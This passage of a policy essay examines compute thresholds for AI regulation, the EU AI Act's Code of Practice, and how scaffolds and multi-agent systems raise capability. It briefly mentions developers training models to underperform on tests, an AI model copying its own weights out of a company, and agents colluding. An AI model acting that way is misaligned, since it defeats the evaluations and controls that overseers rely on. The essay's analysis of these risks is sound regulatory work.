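
Heim and Koessler, then researchers at GovAI, published the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They argue that more training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. Lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. They concede that each of these correlations is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

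They favour a compute threshold anyway, partly because developers can estimate training compute in advance, so a law can require good security from the first day of training. Capability tests come later and are harder to trust, because it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company could choose easy tests or train the model to do badly on them. Compute is harder to game, because a developer that cuts it while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model.

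A compute threshold also spares small firms. Ten times as much compute costs about ten times as much money, so a university group or a start-up with $7 million for computing can afford about 10^25 operations, well below the 10^26 threshold.

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter that identifies which models deserve scrutiny. Evaluations of those models would then determine the safeguards. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, if the developer could drop them after showing that the model was safe. SB 1047 followed part of this scheme, since its ban on release depended on an assessment of risk. But it did not let developers drop requirements by showing that a model was safe, and a company whose covered model turned out to be harmless would still have had to undergo the yearly audit.

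### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first versions of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024, the month of the veto. The model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, so part of its ability comes from inference compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 50 billion parameters therefore uses about 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and about 10^16 to reason for 100,000 tokens, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

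Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it estimates was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It thinks the smaller o1-mini probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, under a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. It bases these guesses on the models' size and OpenAI's resources. The case for the compute filter depends on the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores. That relationship may be different for reasoning models, so Epoch AI does not apply its usual method to them.

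Before o1 appeared, Heim and Koessler acknowledged that the main training run might come to matter less, but they expected any such shift to be gradual. They also doubted that later improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling. The low figure for o1-mini does not prove them wrong about danger, because a model can reason well about mathematics and still be no help with a weapon. But a regulator who relied on the compute filter would have had no reason to check whether o1-mini was dangerous.

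### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose P-1 writes 5 trillion tokens of worked answers and Pellworth uses them to train a student with 50 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, training the student takes 1.5 × 10^24 operations (6 × 5 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12), less than a sixtieth of the threshold. Maldonado notes that student models inherit much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

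She lists other techniques with a similar effect, including quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. SB 1047 handled these better, because a compressed P-1 is arguably still a modified copy of P-1 and therefore a derivative. The student is not a copy, because it has its own weights. The bill required a protocol to address whether a covered model could help create another covered model, but the student is too small to be one.

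A wider definition could include distilled models. New York's RAISE Act covered them at first, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that clause with California's language, according to Maldonado.

### What counts as training

SB 1047 referred to the computing power used to train a model but did not specify which activities counted. Suppose Pellworth builds a second model, P-2, in four steps. It abandons a training run after 3 × 10^25 operations because of a fault. It uses P-1 to generate synthetic training data, which takes 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The successful main run (pre-training) takes 8 × 10^25, and fine-tuning takes another 10^25.

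| What Pellworth counts | Total for P-2 | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All of these and the abandoned run | 1.35 × 10^26 | Yes |

Heim and Koessler recommend the narrowest count of training compute, which covers only pre-training. Research on how capability grows with compute is mostly about pre-training, and fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, often at other companies, so measuring compute again each time would be a burden. The EU AI Act's recitals use a broader count that includes fine-tuning and synthetic data. The narrow count is easier to apply, but it assumes that fine-tuning stays small, and a firm could try to avoid the threshold by moving more of its training into the later stages.

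Whether to count failed runs is harder to decide. If Pellworth threw away the weights, those operations did nothing for P-2, and a measure of capability should leave them out. If it restarted from a version saved before the fault, the operations up to that save did shape the final model. A measure of the firm's resources would include the whole run in both cases.

At $70 million per 10^26 operations, even the highest total would cost about $95 million, so SB 1047's dollar test would have excluded P-2. New York removed its own $100 million floor in the same amendments. Without such a floor, whether a law applies can depend on how operations are counted.

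### The growing number of models above the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations. The paper's median projection is about 10 such models by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from about 60 if investment slumps to more than 500 if it booms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

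These totals depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts new training runs among notable, publicly known models. It treats V3 and R1, both from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A law that counted each released version separately would cover more models.

SB 1047's dollar test would have slowed the growth in the number of covered models. Heim and Koessler cite a trend in which the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend continued, $100 million would buy about 10^27 operations by 2030, before any adjustment for inflation, so the dollar test would in effect have raised the threshold tenfold. But Epoch AI projects that more than 100 models will exceed 10^27 operations by then.

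The agency in charge could have raised the compute figure as well, though it is not obvious that it should have. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Epoch AI reports estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, a capability that once took 10^26 operations might take between about 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 three years later. Heim and Koessler point out that lowering the threshold to match would bring in many more developers, including small ones it was supposed to exclude. They add that the threshold might also need to rise if society gets better at defending itself, or if evaluations show that models of a given size are safe.

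### Can better drafting save the threshold?

Using compute only as a first filter works well as a defence when the threshold covers too many models. If it covers 200 models and 180 are harmless, evaluations can identify the 180 and the law can exempt them, though they still have to be tested. But models below the threshold never undergo evaluation, even if they are harmful. Reasoning models and distilled models that fall below the threshold are therefore a more serious problem for Heim and Koessler's scheme than the growing number of models above it.

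Drafting can close some of the gaps. A statute can specify which operations count, and it can include students of covered models, as New York's first version did. It can also tie the threshold to the largest model so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, that threshold would have been about 4.6 × 10^25 operations when Grok-3 appeared. Each of these fixes makes the threshold less simple, and simplicity was a reason to use compute. For example, a firm that trains a student on text from the internet may not know which model generated the text, or how much compute was used to train that model.

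Maldonado would replace the fixed number with a definition based on capabilities relevant to severe harm. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop the definition with industry and update it regularly. This would cover small models that are unusually capable and exclude large ones that pose no such risk.

A trigger based only on capabilities would come too late for SB 1047's duties to secure the model and prepare a shutdown before training. Using compute to trigger the early duties and capabilities to trigger the later ones seems more workable. Maldonado also wants the category to stay small and to follow the most advanced models. Those aims can conflict with a focus on danger, because a model that could help someone make a weapon last year can still do so after better models overtake it.

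### The number, the measure and the unit

The criticisms that the count is growing and that 10^26 had little technical basis are mostly about the choice of number. A regulator with the power to revise the threshold can respond to both, although it will have to choose between keeping the level of capability constant and keeping the number of developers manageable.

Changing the threshold would not solve the problem of o1-mini or the distilled student, because a threshold low enough to include them would also include a great many weaker models. These cases, like Newsom's point about specialised models, are arguments against using training compute as the measure. A capability-based definition would address them while still regulating one model at a time.

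His point about high-risk settings is an objection to regulating by model, but it points towards rules on how AI is used. Maldonado, like Heim and Koessler, thinks separate rules should handle harms such as discrimination, which depend on how people apply a system, so a frontier law need not cover them.

The accounting disputes are also partly about the unit of regulation. If P-1's synthetic data goes into P-2 and five other models, a regulator has to decide whether to count all 1.5 × 10^25 operations toward each of the six or only a share. Better measurement would not settle this, because the work is part of the company's research as a whole. A trigger based on the company's total spending, such as the one Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, would make the division unnecessary, though someone would still have to define which spending counts.

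## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, four weeks before California's legislators passed SB 1047. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act also relies on training compute, but its main threshold is a tenth of California's. A model that crosses it is only presumed to belong in the strictest class. The provider can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold or add models that fall below it. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

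### Two classes of model

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because this is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test, which a model passes if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The test is not conclusive, since a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech would pass it without being general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

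Some of these models also count as having "systemic risk". Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, additionally requires their providers to evaluate the models and to assess and mitigate risks from their development, placing on the market or use. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities. Pellworth's P-1 was trained with twenty times that threshold.

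Under Article 52, Pellworth must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their computing use before the main training run begins, so P-1's notification would be due before there was a model to test.

Pellworth can argue in its notification that P-1 is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example by forecasting benchmark results well below those of the leading models. Pellworth bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept good safeguards as a reason, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk and needs continuous assessment.

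This gives harmless models a way out that SB 1047 lacked. But the European Commission measures high-impact capabilities against the current frontier rather than a fixed level. A model notified in 2028 with exactly P-1's abilities might therefore fall outside the class despite being no less dangerous.

In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission accepted that some models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and the provider can ask for a reassessment six months later. It could designate a model like o1-mini, which a compute threshold alone would have missed. But someone has to notice the model first, and its provider has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission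 acts.

### Where one model ends and the next begins

A rule that attaches duties to models needs a way to count those models. The guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the beginning of its large pre-training run and treat anything the provider later does to it, before or after release, as part of the same model. Law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) states that further development by the original provider is "never a new model".

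A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the firm doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing that was, and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

P-1 took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a third of that is about 6.7 × 10^25. The fallback figure is about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a twentieth as much.

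| Who trains P-1 further | Operations used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another firm that knows P-1's training compute | 4 × 10^25 | The firm does not become a provider |
| Another firm that knows P-1's training compute | 7 × 10^25 | The firm becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk |
| Another firm that cannot learn or estimate the figure | 4 × 10^25 | The firm becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk |
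| Pellworth | 7 × 10^25 | P-1 remains the same model |

SB 1047 would have treated the firm in the first row as the developer of a new covered model. Under the EU test, the firm has no obligations as a model provider, even though it used four times the computing that would put a model trained from scratch in the strictest class. The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more computing. It expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

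The third row is also odd because, if two firms made identical changes to P-1, the one that Pellworth had told less would have more obligations.

Under the rule for original providers, Pellworth cannot shed its duties by renaming P-1, because it must assess the model's risks continuously for as long as the model exists. The rule can also give improved versions of older models more time to comply. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. On that reading, a company that released a model in July 2025 and greatly improved it a year later would keep the later deadline for the improved version.

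Distillation is harder to classify. Training Pellworth's 50-billion-parameter student took only 1.5 × 10^24 operations, but under the guidelines, the total also includes the computing used to generate non-public synthetic data, even data the developer discards. P-1 has a trillion parameters, so generating the student's 5 trillion training tokens took about 10^25 operations (2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12). That brings the total to 1.15 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The computing used to train P-1 itself doesn't count. If Pellworth published the synthetic data, another firm could train an identical student on it and count only the 1.5 × 10^24 operations.

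A student model distilled from another model may not count as a separate model under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines interpret "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. But a student trained from scratch on trillions of tokens looks much like the product of a new pre-training run. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

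### The Code's duties for each model

Article 55 leaves most of the detail open, and the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), supplies it in ten commitments. Signing is voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, that it complies by other means, and can expect more requests for information. The chapter has much in common with the companies' voluntary frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, by Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), compares the chapter's third draft with what leading companies were already doing.

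| Commitment | Object | Main occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | The company | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| 2. Identify systemic risks | Each model | Before release and after material changes |
| 3. Analyse those risks | Each model | Before release and after material changes, with monitoring while the model is on the market |
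| 4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Each model | Before going ahead with development, release or use |
| 5. Safety safeguards | Each model | Throughout the lifecycle |
| 6. Security | The company's protection of its models | Until the weights are public or deleted |
| 7. Model Report | Each model, or several closely linked ones | Release, material changes and, for the most capable models, every six months |
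| 8. Responsibility for risk | The company | Continuous |
| 9. Serious incidents | The company's tracking and reporting | Between two and 15 days after it learns of its model's involvement |
| 10. Records and public summaries | Each model and the company's decisions | Continuous |

Signatories must examine four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers persuasion aimed at whole populations, a category OpenAI removed from its framework in April 2025. Signatories must also look for other risks the model might pose.

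Testers must draw out the model's full abilities, using scaffolds and tools at least as good as those likely attackers would have, and must match the way customers will use the model. Independent evaluators must normally test it too. The company can skip this step if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

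The company then compares the results with risk tiers, which it must define in terms of capabilities, and adds a safety margin. It can proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their frameworks, but it must justify them to a regulator.

In its Model Report for P-1, Pellworth would explain why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable developments would undermine that conclusion. The report would include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, with only the redactions that national security law requires.

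Pellworth must update the report if further training, new tools or more inference compute materially change what P-1 can do. It must finish the update before offering the changed version to customers. A much better scaffold could therefore trigger a new assessment without any change to the weights.

A signatory must also provide an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is no more dangerous than a model already shown to be safe. Regular disclosure, which the Carnegie proposal also uses, makes it less important to decide when a model counts as new.

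### The Code's duties for the company

The first commitment requires a framework that describes how the company manages risk across all its models with systemic risk. The framework includes an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. At least once a year after a release, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The company can rewrite the framework but must keep it in line with the state of the art, explain each change and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

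Commitment 8 sets out who is responsible for the risk. In the arrangement that Samwald and colleagues presume sufficient for a large company, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, with no responsibility for either, monitors this work. Internal auditors check the whole arrangement for the board. The board must also ensure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

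A signatory has to plan its security against at least two kinds of attacker. One is an outside team roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The other is an insider, which can be a disgruntled employee, a member of senior management or an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers a narrower group. The listed measures include background checks on staff, a register of every device that holds the weights, and sandboxes around models. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

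The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm. The company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, so they can cover an incident during training.

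The Code of Practice protects staff who speak up less than it first appears to. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the Code lists not retaliating against people who take concerns to the authorities as one of several examples of such a culture, rather than as a separate commitment like incident reporting. The EU's whistleblower directive still applies, and may matter more to an employee than the Code does.

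### Before release and during internal use

Several duties begin well before Pellworth sells access to P-1. It notifies the Commission before training, has a framework in place within four weeks and protects the unreleased weights. During development it runs lighter evaluations at points chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a given amount or access widens. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must deal with them before continuing to develop or use the model.

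The full risk assessment and the Model Report, however, are not due until the model goes on the market. If Pellworth's engineers used P-1 for six months before its release, the AI Office might have no Model Report during that time. Anthropic's argument that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use makes this timing hard to defend. The eventual report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, but only after that use has taken place.

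Internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market, according to the European Commission, if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. If Pellworth ran a payment service that could not work without P-1's fraud checks, the model would be on the market even if no customer used it directly. The trading model that Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine does not easily fit either case if the developer trades only with its own money.

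The Commission's 2024 questions and answers suggest wider coverage, because they do not apply the exception for internal use to models with systemic risk. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* also interprets the Act as regulating only models placed on the EU market. A company that trained a powerful model solely to speed up its own AI research, and never meant to release it, could make a serious argument that the Act doesn't apply.

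### AI systems as a separate unit

The Act regulates AI systems and AI models under different rules. Many of the rules for systems depend on the system's intended purpose, such as sorting job applicants. If Pellworth builds a customer-service agent on P-1 and sells it, Pellworth must meet the duties for the model and any that apply to the system. If a bank builds an agent on P-1, Pellworth remains responsible for the model, and the bank may be the provider of the system.

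The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, but Samwald and colleagues also consider the systems around those models. They treat P-1 with a web browser and P-1 without one as versions of the same model. Their list of possible sources of risk includes access to tools, interaction with other AI systems, and a tendency to collude with them. A provider must consider the systems it can reasonably foresee. The system is therefore part of the evidence about a model, but it can't make the chapter apply to a provider.

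The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has been in force since July 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, it made the AI Office exclusively responsible for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. The earlier text, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, already allowed the AI Office to monitor and supervise systems whose provider had also developed the model.

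The amendments made that power exclusive and extended it to corporate groups, but took some systems away from the AI Office. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists among these the systems covered by the product laws in the Act's first annex and those used by courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office would probably supervise Pellworth's own customer-service agent, while a national authority would supervise the bank's.

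A single regulator can now examine the model and the product together for most of what Pellworth builds, because one company made both. The rule depends on a fact about the company, but that fact decides only who supervises. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

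### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. Under the timetable in its guidelines, the Commission gained its main powers over providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards or a recall, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

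The EU's maximum fine depends on the company's turnover, so it remains a deterrent even when a large firm's dangerous model was cheap to train. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of €60 million, whatever its model cost. SB 1047 would instead have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train the model.

The Commission planned to begin cooperatively, with informal contact during training and structured discussions before any formal penalty. It also promised to consider how few outside evaluators there are and how much their methods vary. For signatories, it focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine for commitments they have carried out. This gives the Code's company-level duties some legal weight, although a non-signatory could still argue that Article 55 does not require it to divide responsibility among its executives in a particular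 way.

### Company duties that depend on a model

Like SB 1047, the EU arrangement is a hybrid. It works reasonably well for the largest developers, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on training has almost certainly passed 10^25 operations. Once one of its models qualifies, the company needs the framework, the risk officers and the incident procedures.

The link is less reliable when the classification changes. As more models pass 10^25 operations, the Commission will come under pressure to raise the threshold. If it rose to 10^26, a company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations would no longer have to submit a Model Report, which may be sensible. But unless the Commission designated the model, the company would also lose its duties under the Code to guard against insiders and report serious incidents, even though its staff and servers hadn't changed.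 The Commission can't change how many models it reviews without also changing how many companies it holds to these standards.

The Code has a bigger gap for companies that build powerful products without training large models. Suppose a firm rents access to P-1, adds an elaborate scaffold and sells an agent that can run a company's computer network. The firm has trained nothing, so it never reaches the one-third criterion. It may have duties for the system, but none of the Code's ten commitments apply to it. Pellworth has to consider such uses, as far as it can foresee them, when it assesses P-1. But Pellworth doesn't vet the other firm's employees, and it may not learn what the agent has done until a customer complains.

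## Systems built from many models, scaffolds and agents

The firm that sells an agent built on P-1 may be selling something much more capable than the model Pellworth tested. Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how large that difference can be.

### One model on two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people. The foundation's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports a best score of 62.7 per cent on one harness and 99.9 per cent on another, published the same day.

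The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary.

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100, allow a fairer comparison.

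| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Changing the harness added 36 to 81 percentage points at the same reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

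The better runs also used less computing. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. But in the earlier comparison of scaffolds around Codex, the better scaffolds used more computing. A regulator who measured capability by inference compute would have ranked the Astra runs in the wrong order.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and it believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with that harness. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model performs with its provider's own tools. ARC Prize will publish both results, clearly labelled. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals. For the same reason, the scores provide little evidence of how much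 a scaffold would help someone design a weapon.

These labels are easy to leave out. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed much of Sol's poor result to the harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's later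 tests of Astra support its explanation.

OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and uses them in its products, so the adapter may have removed a handicap more than it added an ability. This distinction matters little to a regulator, because customers get the version with memory. No test measures a model entirely alone, because software always has to pass it the task and control what information it retains.

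### Systems that combine several models

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system that scored 72.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize verified the score and announced it in February 2026, when it was the highest on the leaderboard.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 makes 21 of them, Google's Gemini 3 makes seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. Some attempts work from text and some from a picture, while others write a program to transform the grid. Three more runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each judge reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and picks two answers. A points system then combines the judges' choices.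 On the hardest puzzles, most attempts tend to share the same mistake, so a majority vote would often be wrong. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, the judges got seven more test grids right than a vote would have.

GPT-5.2 at the same reasoning setting scored 52.9 per cent by itself, for $1.90 a puzzle. Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher but cost $38.99 a puzzle, about 20 times as much. Failed requests probably wasted part of that money, since his own run on the public puzzles cost half as much and scored 76.1 per cent. The verified run also used a mode of OpenAI's service that disabled tool calls, so the models could not test and repair their programs. Land adds that newer single models soon narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

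Google's AI co-mathematician, a tool for research mathematicians, has a more elaborate hierarchy. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe a project coordinator that sets goals with the user and assigns them to parallel workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. Reviewer agents then check the results.

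Epoch AI tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, had scored 19 per cent. Epoch AI normally limits how many tokens a model can use, but the co-mathematician had no such limit and could work on a problem for up to 48 hours. Zheng and colleagues accept that it used more computing but give no figure, comparing each attempt to a long session of AI-assisted programming. It is therefore unclear how much of the 29-point gain came from dividing the work among agents and how much from the extra computing.

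An earlier example is Claude's research feature. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent, running Claude Opus 4, that plans a search and gives parts of it to subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. The subagents work in parallel, each with its own context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). On an internal test, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. Anthropic did not publish the scores, so the improvement could be from 10 to 19 per cent or from 40 to 76.

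Single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. But upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7 did.

### What a test of one model can miss

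Suppose Pellworth has promised stronger safeguards if P-1 can complete 60 per cent of a set of simulated network intrusions. P-1 completes 40 per cent in Pellworth's plain harness, so the company releases it with its existing safeguards. A customer's scaffold then raises the figure to 70 per cent. Pellworth followed its procedure but tested a weaker system than the one the customer uses. A 30-point gain is in line with the results on games and mathematics, though scaffolds may not help as much with hacking.

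Combinations of small models present a different problem. Suppose each of the forty models that Pellworth combined into an agent took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. None reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25, but their combined training compute is 2 × 10^26, the same as P-1's. A law could add the figures together, but regulators could not tell from the total whether the models work well together or just make the same mistakes.

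In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of less capable agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could search for company filings, another could extract the figures and a third could analyse the trends, while a fourth assigned the work and assembled the result. They call the large-scale version of this "patchwork AGI" and warn that there might be no clear moment when it arrives. Regulators would have to watch for networks that routinely solve problems no single member can solve.

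This is a hypothesis about future networks, and the benchmark results support only part of it. The systems from Land, Google and Anthropic all beat the single models they were compared with, but they relied on some of the leading companies' strongest models at the time, which compute thresholds are meant to cover. None of these results shows a group of weak models outperforming a strong one, and Anthropic's finding about the newer Sonnet model suggests that model quality matters a great deal.

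A group of agents can also fail in ways that a single model does not. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that even perfectly aligned agents could fail collectively, for instance by agreeing too soon on a wrong answer or reusing each other's errors. Similarly, when an agent in Google's co-mathematician cannot repair a flawed proof, repeated rounds of review sometimes produce a version in which the reviewer agents no longer notice the flaw. Zheng and colleagues consider this relatively rare, but testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on single questions would not have revealed it.

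Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the EU AI Act's use of the word "model" in its general-purpose rules was becoming a liability as systems and agents became important sources of risk. Many researchers at the time thought that larger training runs were bringing diminishing returns, but his point about the wording doesn't depend on that. The Code of Practice has since partly addressed the problem by requiring signatories to consider the systems around their models.

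### Testing a model in its strongest scaffold

Supporters of model-level rules can reply that evaluators should test each model in the strongest scaffold they know. The Code of Practice already includes a similar provision, and OpenAI recommends evaluations that use the same settings as its own products. Such testing would prevent the most avoidable errors and need not be expensive. Running Land's system on 120 puzzles, at $38.99 each, costs less than $5,000.

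But the evaluator may not know about the strongest scaffold the developer knows of. The two settings that tripled Sol's score were standard in ChatGPT and Codex, yet a prominent benchmark ran without them. OpenAI says this had happened before. Customers' scaffolds are even harder to learn about, because a company that has built a good one has good reason to keep it secret.

Better scaffolds also appear after a model has been tested. Repeating the evaluation every few months, as Anthropic and the Code's signatories have committed to do, shortens the wait before the model is tested with them. A developer could also leave a safety margin for future improvements, but it would have to guess the size. Anthropic dropped its fixed margin for lack of evidence, and the Astra results are little help, because the gain from a new harness was more than twice as large at low effort as at maximum effort.

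Building a good scaffold also takes work. Land spent several months on his and found that some plausible improvements, such as having the models refine their answers repeatedly, made the results worse. An evaluator might need to do as much work for each type of harm. The model can also build some of the tools itself. When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. An evaluator who tests a model only with tools chosen in advance will miss abilities that depend on tools the model makes later.

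The reply is weakest when a system combines models from several companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each test their own model thoroughly without anyone testing Land's combination of all three. Twenty models can form 1,140 groups of three, and each group can be arranged in many ways. Only the person who builds a particular combination is in a good position to test it, and may have no duty to do so.

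### Builders that train no models

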